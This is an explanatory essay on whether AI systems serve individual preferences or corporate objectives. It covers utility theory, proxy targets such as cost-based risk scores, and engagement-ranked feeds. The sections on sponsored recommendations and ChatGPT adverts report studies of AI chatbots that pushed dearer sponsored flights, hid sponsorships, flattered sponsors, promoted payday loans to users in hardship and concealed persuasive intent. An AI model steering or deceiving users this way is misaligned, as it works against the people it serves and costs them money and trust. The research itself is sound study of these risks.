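# Individual human preferences and corporate objectives in AI systems

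## Preferences, utility functions and who sets an AI system's objective

An AI system that recommends a treatment, a product or a post has to rank the possible outcomes. It may rank them by the wishes of the person it serves, the commercial aims of the company behind it, or a quantity that an institution can easily count, such as cost per patient or minutes spent in an app. Doctors, economists and researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) have all asked whose ranking the system should use. One answer is to let each person write down their own preferences and have the system use those. Medicine has the longest experience with this because analysts there began to separate patients' values from medical probabilities in the 1950s.

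### The growth-hormone case

Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, presented one case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in three separate sessions. The patient was a 14-year-old boy whose height had always been at the 10th percentile for his age. His growth hormone peaked at 8 nanograms per millilitre in a stimulation test. He had no relevant mutation, and his bone age was 15, so his growth was not delayed. When prompted to act as a paediatric endocrinologist, GPT-4 wrote to the boy's insurer urging growth hormone treatment as soon as possible. As the insurer's representative, it refused the request because the treatment was not clearly medically necessary. As the parents, it wrote the boy an affectionate letter arguing against the injections.

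The two letters use the same facts to support opposite conclusions. The physician's letter treats a bone age of 15 as a sign that the window for treatment is closing, while the insurer's treats it as a sign that the boy is growing as expected. Both letters cite standard guidelines. They can do so because the boy's hormone reading of 8 is below the normal range in the United States, which starts above 10, but within the range in many other countries, which starts above 7.

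The demonstration is narrower than some retellings suggest. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a model whose clinical judgment changed with its frame of reference, but omits the prompts' instructions. The physician's prompt called for a letter seeking approval, and the parents' prompt called for a letter discouraging the boy. Only the insurer's prompt left the verdict open, and the role was a strong hint. The case therefore shows that GPT-4 could produce a fluent medical argument for whichever party instructed it, which is worrying, but it doesn't show what the model would have advised a neutral questioner. It is also a single case, run in May 2024 on a model that newer ones have since surpassed. More recently, *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how clinical models respond to patients' stated values.

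The boy's case is a useful example because better science would not settle it. Yu and colleagues compare it with that of an 8-year-old who is below the 3rd percentile, has a hormone peak under 2 and carries a rare mutation in the growth-hormone gene, and whose treatment they regard as uncontroversial. For the 14-year-old, even doctors who agreed on the hormone threshold could disagree about whether gaining perhaps 2 centimetres of height is worth two years of daily injections with rare adverse effects. The boy might think it is, even if his insurer does not.

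Training also gives a model default values, the priorities its choices show when nobody has stated a preference. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then pay people to write example answers for it to imitate. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters rank the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns from those rankings to score outputs as the raters would, and the developers train the language model to produce outputs that score well. A small group can have a large effect. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters, and human raters preferred its outputs to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The contractors followed OpenAI's instructions, and none of them was the particular person a given answer would affect, such as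 a doctor's patient.

### Preferences, utilities and probabilities

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, whether they state it or show it by choosing. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In medicine, the number usually runs from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and analysts call it a health-state utility.

Not every set of preferences can be represented by a utility function. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, name three conditions. Preferences must be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two outcomes. They must be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They must also be continuous, which roughly means that a tiny change in an outcome cannot overturn a clear preference. A patient who always prefers longer survival, and considers comfort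 only to break an exact tie, fails the last condition. No utility function can represent this patient's preferences, because each survival time would need its own interval of numbers to rank the levels of comfort, and a continuous scale has too many survival times to give each one an interval that doesn't overlap the others.

Ordinary patients probably fail to fit a utility function for more mundane reasons. People pursue several goals at once and shift the weights between them, so their behaviour may match no utility function at all, as Korinek and Balwit concede. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and criticises the whole "preferentist" approach, which treats people as approximate maximisers of a utility function and expected utility as the standard of rational action. It is safest to treat a utility function as a model of a patient that may be inaccurate.

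Expected utility brings in uncertainty. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

where p is the probability of the outcome if the person takes the action, u is its utility to that person, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. If a treatment restores full health with probability 0.95 and otherwise leaves the patient in a state worth 0.9 to her, its expected utility is (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 0.9) = 0.995. The rule then says to pick the action with the highest total. *Decision Theory in Medicine* is explicit that the value in this product measures the decision maker's own preference for the outcome.

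Scores of 1, 2 and 3 rank three outcomes as well as scores of 1, 2 and 300, but the gaps between them matter when the scores are multiplied by probabilities. An equal chance of the best or worst outcome is worth 2 under the first set of scores, the same as the middle outcome for certain. Under the second set, it is worth about 150. Analysts therefore need methods that measure how strongly a patient prefers one state of health to another, such as asking what risk of death she would accept to escape the worse one.

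Medical decision analysis keeps p and u apart because they come from different sources. *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Bundorf and Polyakova, 2022) describes them as two kinds of information that a decision requires. Trials and records can show the boy's doctor how likely a 2-centimetre gain is, but not how much it is worth to the boy. Keeping the two separate lets a critic challenge the probability without questioning the patient's values, and lets the patient change those values without disputing the science. The analysis can still fail if it leaves out an outcome or measures either quantity badly, but a reader can find where it went wrong.

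A bare recommendation hides a judgement about how bad each possible mistake is. Suppose a diagnostic tool advises a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 10 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent, the expected harms of the two options are equal, so 0.1 times the harm of a missed cancer must equal 0.9 times the harm of a needless biopsy. The threshold therefore implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad, and the tool applies that ratio to every patient even if nobody entered it explicitly. Stanford HAI (the university's institute for human-centred AI) points out that patients weigh these two mistakes differently. A patient who dreads the procedure might put the ratio at four, which would raise her threshold to 20 per cent.

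### What a company's "utility function" is

Critics of commercial AI sometimes speak of a corporate utility function. Strictly, this would be a rule that scores every outcome from the company's point of view, with exact trade-offs between revenue, lawsuits, staff morale and customers' health. Few firms write down such a rule. Foster and Rawski specify a "firm-specific utility function" covering several groups of stakeholders, but for an experiment on AI managers that uses synthetic data in a stylised economy.

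More fundamentally, a company may have no consistent preferences, because it is made up of many people, and majority votes can run in a circle even when each voter's preferences are orderly. A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Korinek and Balwit therefore treat a business as an agent with goals only where that description is useful. For most purposes, "corporate objective" is the better term. It means what a company's system is built or instructed to increase, such as revenue or the time users spend on it, and it can be observed, at least in principle, without a theory of what the company as a whole wants.

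The objective is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what matters. Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, they call it a failure of direct alignment, meaning alignment with the goals of whoever runs the system. If he does not mind, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment, since the harm falls on everyone else. The code could be identical in both cases. Better engineering might fix the first failure, but in the second case it would only help Mark pursue his goal more effectively.

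Proxies are used even where there is no profit motive or large model. Doctors estimate kidney function with a short equation based on creatinine, a waste product in the blood, because measuring the filtration rate directly is harder. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate according to whether the patient was Black, which brought it closer to the measured rate. Major hospitals objected that the adjustment could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force recommended a new equation without race. Yu and colleagues observe that choosing accuracy as the target was already a value judgment.

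Several parties can set the objective of a general-purpose language model. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes three "principals" whose instructions carry weight: Anthropic, operators and users. Operators are businesses that deploy a model in their own products and instruct it, while users deal with the system directly. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* sets out a similar chain of command, in which the platform's instructions come first, then the developer's (OpenAI's word for the operator), then the user's. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" more broadly, for whoever creates and controls the system.

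If a hospital builds an assistant on one of these models and a doctor types the questions, the hospital is the operator, the doctor is the user, and the patient is neither. Her preferences can influence the assistant only if the doctor passes them on and the hospital's instructions allow the assistant to consider them. An insurer that uses the same model to review claims has its own financial interest in how the model is instructed. According to Harvard Magazine, Isaac Kohane, a co-author of the growth-hormone article, estimates that a 3 per cent fall in authorisation rates across the health system could redirect billions of dollars.

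### The proposal, and two patients

The proposal is to give patients, customers and news feed readers a say in the system's decisions through a stored record of their preferences, which the system consults. The record has to be explicit so that the person and an outside auditor can read it. With a reward model or a habit of prompting, they would have to guess the priorities. The record also has to be detailed enough to settle the trade-offs that come up in practice, and an entry such as "prefers quality of life" settles few of them. Finally, the person has to control the record, which means being able to inspect it, correct it and have the system act on the correction. Control is the requirement a company could most easily drop, and if only the company can use the record, it can use those detailed preferences to sell the person things very effectively.

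Other proposals are similar but not the same. In a lecture summarised in Mount Sinai's *A Thoughtful Way to Adopt AI in Health Care*, Kohane called for personal models that account for the needs of patients, caretakers, doctors and other stakeholders. Such models would still have to balance competing interests, and someone would have to decide how much each counts. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports on a plan for labels that would disclose a clinical tool's priorities, such as whether it favours saving money or aggressive treatment. A label would help a hospital choose between tools, but the patient would still be subject to the chosen tool's priorities.

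In an invented example, two patients, Ruth and Colin, have the same illness and the same two treatment options. Treatment A gives 24 months of life with heavy side effects and costs $90,000. Treatment B gives 15 months with light side effects and costs $30,000. For simplicity, the survival times are certain. Both patients assign a utility of 0.9 to life with the light side effects. A treatment's score is the months of life it gives multiplied by the patient's utility for living with its side effects, so B scores 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 for both patients.

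Ruth and Colin rate living with heavy side effects differently. Ruth rates it at 0.5, so A scores 24 × 0.5 = 12 for her and B is better. Colin rates it at 0.8, so A scores 19.2 and is better for him. Suppose a hospital's system uses a population average of 0.65 instead of asking them. A then scores 15.6, and the system recommends it to both. A payer's system that minimises cost recommends B to both.

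| Basis of the recommendation | Ruth gets | Colin gets | Loss, by the patient's own score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient's own rating | B | A | None | $120,000 |
| Population average of 0.65 | A | A | Ruth loses 1.5 | $180,000 |
| Lowest cost | B | B | Colin loses 5.7 | $60,000 |

Each institutional rule gives one patient the wrong treatment, though neither contains a medical error. The average happens to be exactly right for this pair, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8, yet using it still gives Ruth the wrong treatment at an extra $60,000. The payer's rule is easier to defend, because the $60,000 it saves on Colin would buy treatment B for two other people, and a health system with a fixed budget can't ignore them. But that is an argument about how to share money among patients, and it should be made openly, not concealed by a system that simply tells Colin that B is best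 for him.

The break-even point is a rating of 0.5625 for the heavy side effects, since 24 × 0.5625 = 13.5. Colin's rating is far above it. Ruth's is close enough that a measurement error of 0.07 would reverse her recommendation, so a system that treated her rating as exact could give her the wrong recommendation while following its instructions perfectly.

The single number can also misrepresent Ruth's preferences because multiplying months by a utility assumes that a month in a given state counts the same whenever it comes. Suppose her daughter is getting married in twenty months, and only treatment A gets Ruth to the wedding. She may well want A despite its heavy side effects, even though her rating of 0.5 favors B. Her record would need to include the wedding date to account for this.

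## How a company's or institution's objective enters the system

An institution's objective is rarely as easy to see in a working system as it was in the example of Ruth and Colin, where the hospital's average and the payer's cost rule were each a single line that anyone could read. It can enter when engineers choose what a model predicts, when they set the weights in a ranking formula, when they tell human raters what counts as a good answer, when a business writes the model's instructions, or when a sponsor pays for a recommendation. Some of these are much easier to find and undo than others. A business can rewrite a model's instructions in a minute, but engineers have to retrain the model to change what it has learned to predict.

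### The quantity a model predicts

Health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the programmes use a risk score to choose patients. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, developers often build that score by predicting each patient's future cost. "Risk" in such a score means expected cost, which overlaps with medical need but isn't the same.

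In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm of this type. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The disparity arose because the algorithm's target was patients' expected medical bills. Black patients had less access to care, so they had lower bills, and therefore lower scores, than equally sick white patients.

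Suppose two patients have the same heart disease and diabetes. One sees her doctors often, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other misses appointments because she can't get time off work, and her care costs $7,000. A model that predicted cost perfectly would rank the first patient well above the second. More data or a better model would make the cost predictions more accurate, but wouldn't move the second patient up the list.

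Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the researchers took their finding to the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed it on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they changed the algorithm's target from cost to a mix of cost and the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than 80 per cent on one measure. The manufacturer's cooperation suggests that it had never wanted the disparity and had chosen cost for convenience. But an insurer that wants to cut spending has good reason to predict who will be expensive, and for that purpose cost was the right target. Even the improved score leaves out what patients would like done about their illnesses.

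### The weights in a ranking formula

A news feed usually relies on several predictions. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including whether the user would retweet it, reply to it, or linger on it for at least two minutes. A designer can combine such predictions into one ranking by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding the results.

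Suppose one post has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, while a second has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts *w*, the first post scores 0.10 + 0.01*w* and the second scores 0.04 + 0.03*w*, so the second ranks higher whenever *w* is above 3. If angry posts draw replies and pleasant ones draw likes, whoever sets *w* affects how angry the feed will be, perhaps without having thought about anger.

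Mark, the engineer in Korinek and Balwit's fictional example, has an engagement model that polarises its users. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured something close to his problem in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. They also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets shuffled together and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. The researchers left out advertisements, so any difference between the two sets came from the ranking alone.

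The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the chronological feed's tweets varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24. Readers felt worse about those opponents after reading the tweets, by 0.17. That last effect is small, but it comes from ten tweets, and the audit can't show whether it builds up over months or wears off.

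Users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for them. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. A company that measures time spent can therefore sincerely say that its users like the feed. Time spent measures what people do while scrolling, which can differ from what they say when asked.

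Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by how much users said they valued them. The new feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile, though it may also have shown people more opinions they already agreed with. This part of the study was exploratory, and the figures describe Twitter as it stood in early 2023, since its owner's plans for the feed have changed more than once since then. Any platform could run the same comparison on its own users.

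### Raters, fine-tuning and the operator's prompt

A developer can build a company's objective into a chatbot by telling human raters what to reward. A travel company, for example, might instruct its raters to mark down any answer that sends a customer to a rival's website. Training the chatbot with a reward model built from those ratings would lead it to avoid such answers, and nothing in its prompt would show why. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions reward modelling as one way to steer a chatbot towards sponsors, but its experiments use only prompts.

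A firm can also write its objective down and train a model on it directly. Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, put a language model in charge of an imaginary company, where it sets output, wages and spending on public benefits. Each decision affects four groups: shareholders (through profit, *S*), employees (through pay above the least they would accept, *E*), consumers (through the gap between what they would have paid and the price, *C*) and society (through the public benefit, *P*). The firm's utility is

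U = (θ₁S^ρ + θ₂E^ρ + θ₃C^ρ + θ₄P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The θs set how much each group counts, and the exponent ρ determines whether one group's gain can make up for another's loss. Suppose there are two groups, each weighted at one half. If ρ is 1, a decision that gives shareholders 100 and employees nothing scores 50, the same as one that gives each group 50. If ρ is 0.5, the lopsided decision scores only 25, while the even one still scores 50. A firm that picks the lower value is saying that it won't sacrifice its employees' entire gain from working there for profit.

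The experiments measured the model's choices first with no context, then with an industry and a firm's objectives described in the prompt, and finally after fine-tuning (further training) on the utility function. Fine-tuning significantly improved the consistency of the model's decisions and their fit with the firm's objectives. Foster and Rawski think this approach would improve accountability, since managers could trace a disputed decision back to the θs and reconsider them. Accountability improves only if outsiders can see the θs, because a firm could use the same technique while secretly giving θ₁ nearly all the weight. The formula also combines all consumers into one total, so Ruth's loss and Colin's gain would cancel. Because the experiments used synthetic data, they can show only that the method works in principle.

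Most businesses that deploy a chatbot will never fine-tune one. They write a prompt, which costs almost nothing and can change the system's output a great deal, as the growth-hormone letters showed. Proponents of labels that disclose a clinical tool's values offer a more everyday, hypothetical example. A 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan to rule out rare but serious conditions. A system tuned by his insurer recommends waiting and suggests that physical therapy could speed his recovery. A doctor could defend either course. The influence is hard to detect because the scan does help rule out those conditions, as well as bringing the hospital money. From the recommendation alone, the man can't tell whether a prompt, a training target or honest clinical judgement produced it.

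### Sponsored recommendations

Payment gives the operator a direct financial stake in one particular answer. Wu and colleagues list seven ways that stake can conflict with what the user needs, drawing on the linguist Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation and on American advertising regulation. They tested 23 language models from seven families, using a smaller set for the last two conflicts.

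| Conflict | Response that favours the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two equivalent products, the sponsored one dearer | Recommend the sponsored one | 18 of 23 did so more than half the time |
| User asks to buy from a vendor that isn't a sponsor | Bring up a sponsored alternative | Every model did so at least sometimes, Grok 4.1 Fast always |
| User needs information about both products | Lie about the sponsored one, or flatter it | No false facts found; Grok 4.1 Fast flattered it about 95% of the time, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never |
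| User might distrust a sponsored suggestion | Keep quiet about the sponsorship | 65% on average |
| Sponsored product has a flaw | Leave the flaw out | 21% on average left out the price |
| Model can do the task itself | Recommend a paid service | All solved the maths problem; Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a study service in 47% of replies, GPT-5.1 in none |
| Sponsor's service is likely to harm the user | Recommend it anyway | At least 60% for every model except Claude 4.5 Opus (0 to 1%) |

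The figures for flattery, undisclosed sponsorship and missing prices cover only replies in which a model brought up the sponsored flight.

In the main task, the model had to suggest a flight from New York to Mumbai. The prompt described the model as an assistant on a booking website and named three sponsoring airlines, which the researchers drew at random in each trial so that no brand's reputation could skew the result. The model chose between two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $699. Grok 4.1 Fast suggested the sponsored flight 83 per cent of the time, Qwen 3 Next 70 per cent, GPT-5.1 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 per cent.

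These were laboratory trials with invented customers, and the prompts suggested favouring sponsors but never ordered it. One version read "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". A model that picks the cheap flight isn't disobeying anyone, so its choice is some evidence of its default values. But an operator may legitimately ask an assistant to favour its partners, much as a supermarket sells its best shelf space, and a model that goes along with the request is doing roughly what developers train models to do. Recommending a flight at twice the price is bad service, and it is worse if the model doesn't mention the sponsorship, which Wu and colleagues think could break rules against deceptive advertising.

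When the researchers added a line instructing each model to act only in the customer's interests, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still did so at rates well above zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, frequently at rates above 90 per cent. An operator therefore can't assume that adding one such instruction will make a model put customers first.

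The most alarming test involved payday loans, with a user who might be short of rent or unable to buy insulin for a younger brother. The prompt instructed the model to promote two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, but only when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". GPT-5.1 suggested the lenders 71 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next did so 100 per cent of the time when they did little or no reasoning first. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested them, even with the same prompt.

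Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten newer open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and two of the original OpenAI models. The flight result broadly held. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. GPT-4o recommended it 45 per cent of the time, well below the roughly 71 per cent they infer from the original study, possibly because OpenAI had updated the model in between. Small choices in the set-up also affected the measured rate, which was 4.7 per cent in their first attempt because the grading model reached its length limit before giving a verdict.

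The two OpenAI models reportedly promoted payday loans in 200 of 200 trials, and the other models did so in 958 of 1,000. I would not rely on the exact figures.

A keyword search counted the promotions, and its search terms included general phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned the user against payday loans counted as promoting them. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and put the overcount below 2 per cent, but 30 is too few to establish that, because even if none of them were miscounted, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Wu and colleagues also don't give a rate for the same questions with no sponsor in the prompt, which would show how often the models bring up such lenders anyway.

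Users can reduce sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. When they did, the rate fell to 1.0 per cent in the open-weight models and to zero in the two OpenAI models. The request takes a sentence or two, about thirty tokens. It works for flights because the cheaper option is there to compare, but users have to suspect a problem before they think to ask.

### Who gets the dearer flight

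Wu and colleagues also described the customer to the models, for example as a neurosurgeon or a fast-food worker. On average the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 per cent of the well-off customers and 48.6 per cent of the poorer ones. Letting the models reason before answering widened the gap, mainly because they then recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers more often.

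The two groups of customers differed in their reasons for travelling as well as in income. The well-off customers wanted to go to a concert, a retreat or a summer holiday, while the poorer ones had a family member in need or an urgent problem at home, so a model might respond to the emergency as much as to the income. A second experiment stated the customer's wealth, at between $400 and $200,000, and most models took it into account, though some did so badly. When the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21.4 per cent of the time on average.

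That experiment also varied the commission, which makes it possible to ask whether the models were trading the customer's money against the company's. A simple case shows what such a trade would look like. One flight costs $500 and pays no commission. An equivalent flight costs $900 and pays the website $60. Give the customer's saving a weight of *w* and the commission a weight of 1 − *w*. The cheaper flight then scores 400*w* and the dearer one 60(1 − *w*), so the system picks the dearer flight only if

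60(1 − *w*) > 400*w*, which means *w* < 60/460, or about 0.13.

At that point, a dollar for the company counts as much as $6.67 for the customer. A system that weighted the customer's dollar at least a fifth as much as the company's would book the cheaper flight.

The threshold rises with the commission. At the middle of the price ranges in the Mumbai task, where the sponsored flight costs $750 more, the threshold is about 0.02 for a 1 per cent commission and 0.26 for a 20 per cent one. A system with a fixed weight of 0.1 would therefore recommend the cheaper flight at the low commission and the more expensive one at the high commission. The language models did not follow this pattern consistently. They responded more reliably to the customer's finances than to the size of the commission, although some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that the rate had little room to rise.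 The request to favour sponsors seems to account for most of the effect, whatever the sponsors paid. A company can therefore get the more expensive flight recommended without weighing its commission against the customer's extra cost.

### Whether people notice

How much a company's objective matters depends partly on whether people follow the system's recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a real book using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so by chance alone about 20 per cent of the books chosen would be sponsored.

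When sponsored books appeared near the top of the search results, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent did. The figure rose to 61.2 per cent when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered it only to 55.5 per cent, a difference too small to rule out chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent to persuade, the figure was 40.7 per cent, and hardly anyone could tell which books it had promoted.

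The harm in this experiment was slight. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and people steered to them kept their book instead of a $1 bonus about as often as anyone else. A sponsored flight at double the price would do more harm. Moving a product up the list and having the chatbot argue for it are both advertising, but the first had little effect and the second had a large one. Ryan Liu, a co-author of the flight study, told Yashee of The Indian Express that people can usually spot an advert on Instagram by the edges of the post, whereas one in a chatbot's answer could begin in the middle of a sentence.

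### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT told people what to buy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, under the launch terms labelled adverts appear below an answer when a product matches the conversation, and OpenAI keeps them away from health, mental health and politics. Personalised adverts are on by default, but users can switch them off, according to 444.hu's *Ami elkerülhetetlen volt* (2026).

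OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. By 21 October 2026 it was extending adverts to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Annualised advertising revenue had reached $1 billion. The adverts appear only on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. OpenAI has also announced a trial of picture adverts beside ChatGPT's generated images. It says these, too, will not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026).

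That assurance comes from OpenAI itself. The outside firms it has brought in, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, help advertisers see where their adverts appear, but they don't test the answers. The flight and payday-loan experiments show what OpenAI's models could do if given a sponsorship prompt, but not whether OpenAI gives them one, because the researchers wrote the sponsorship into the prompt themselves. A direct test would put the same shopping questions to ad-supported and ad-free accounts running the same model, before and after a brand begins to advertise, and look for a shift towards that brand.

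The book experiment suggests that a labelled advert beneath an independent answer is one of the milder forms of commercial influence, and the formats now in development look stronger. OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers in September, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company's plan to let businesses reach consumers in "more native ways". An agent that works for a business and talks to the customer could persuade in ways a static advert can't, even if advertisers don't influence ChatGPT's own answers. Advertising could also influence the model more slowly, because adverts earn more when people use ChatGPT more. A company could train its model to prolong conversations and still say truthfully that no advertiser had altered an answer.

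OpenAI defends adverts on the grounds that they pay for free and low-cost access. This is a serious argument, because only around 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid for it, according to estimates from early 2025. Wu and colleagues reply that an ad-supported assistant will probably serve its users substantially less well than an ad-free one. But someone who can't afford a subscription may otherwise face a tighter usage limit or have no assistant at all, and a good answer with an advert under it is better than either. The argument weakens as advertising begins to influence the answer itself, because people who can't pay $20 a month for the ad-free Plus plan can also least afford to be steered to a more expensive flight.

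## Ways to write down a person's preferences

A system can put a person's priorities ahead of a sponsor's only if it has the person's priorities in a form it can use. Ruth's record so far contains only her rating of 0.5 for life with heavy side effects, and it leaves out her daughter's wedding in twenty months. Several formats could hold more, and they differ in what they can express, whether Ruth can read and correct them, and whether a system can compute a choice from them. Her options are still treatment A, which gives 24 months with heavy side effects, and treatment B, which gives 15 months with light ones.

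### Weights and scores

A multi-attribute utility function splits an outcome into attributes, such as length of life and comfort, scores each one and combines the scores. Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, set out the method at book length, and Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, surveyed it briefly. The simplest version is additive:

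u(*x*) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the level of one attribute and uᵢ scores that level from 0 to 1. The weight kᵢ is the value of moving the attribute from its worst level to its best, and the weights add up to 1. With invented weights, Ruth's record might look like this:

| Attribute | Weight | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life, as a share of 24 months | 0.4 | 1 | 0.625 |
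| Comfort, by Ruth's own ratings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Being at the wedding | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.75 | 0.70 |

A wins, but without the wedding it would lose, 0.65 to 0.70. Ruth may not know whether 0.5 is the right weight for comfort, so it helps to convert the weights into months. Twenty-four months are worth 0.4, so the wedding is worth six months, and having light rather than heavy side effects is worth twelve. She can probably tell whether she would give up a year of life to feel better for the rest of her life.

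The additive form assumes that comfort is worth the same however long Ruth lives. If she had only ten months left, the function would still treat light side effects as worth twelve months of life. Taken literally, it scores dying at once with light side effects above living ten months with heavy ones. Her original score, months multiplied by a rating, avoids this because comfort adds nothing without time to enjoy it.

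Keeney gives conditions that limit the choice of formula when there are at least three attributes. Take length of life. Ruth's trade-offs between it and any other attribute must not depend on the levels of the remaining ones (preferential independence). Her choices between gambles on length of life must not depend on the levels of any of the others (utility independence). If both conditions hold, her utility function is either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is

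1 + k·u(*x*) = [1 + k·k₁u₁(x₁)] × … × [1 + k·kₙuₙ(xₙ)]

where the extra constant k lets the value of one attribute depend on the others. The form is additive if the weights add up to 1 and multiplicative if they don't. Keeney accepts that either can be a good approximation when the conditions hold only roughly, and that an analyst can fit different functions to different ranges. Ruth's additive function is tolerable between 15 and 24 months, which is where her real options lie.

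Dropping the independence conditions means asking more questions. In a study that Keeney describes, Yntema and Klem had twenty US Air Force pilots judge the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. Their more general formula needed three scoring functions and eight constants. They compared its results with each pilot's choices between forty pairs of landings and found the match satisfactory. Keeney built a two-attribute function for a hospital nurse who ordered blood and had to balance shortages against blood that expired unused. She had no scientific training, but the function seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well. However, Keeney helped her through the process, and a patient filling in a form alone would not have that help.

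The weights in the formula can also be somebody else's. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that self-driving cars commonly choose a path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights in test scenarios, and passengers have no say in them.

### Rankings that depend on circumstances

Ruth might find it easier to give rankings than weights. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) designed the conditional preference network, or CP-net, for people who can't or won't supply numbers. For each feature of an outcome, the person names its parents, which are the other features that affect how she ranks its possible values. She then ranks those values for every combination of the parents' values. Each ranking applies when all other features are equal.

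In their example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. These statements rank all four possible dinners, from best to worst: fish with white, fish with red, vegetable with red, vegetable with white. Fish soup with red wine ranks above vegetable soup with red wine, even though she wants white with fish, because she prefers fish soup when the wine is the same. By making her choice of wine depend on the soup, she gave the soup priority without explicitly ranking soup above wine.

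Ruth can truthfully say that, all else equal, she prefers 24 months to 15 and light side effects to heavy ones. Together, these two statements put 24 months with light side effects first and 15 months with heavy ones last. A and B fall in between, and the network doesn't rank them against each other, because neither statement covers a choice in which one feature improves and the other gets worse. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that such statements don't settle trade-offs. The statements also leave out risk, which is a serious omission in medicine.

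Ruth could instead make the treatment a feature and the wedding its parent, choosing A if only A would let her attend and B otherwise. A system could follow that immediately, but Ruth would have made the decision herself, and the entry wouldn't help if her doctor offered a treatment C.

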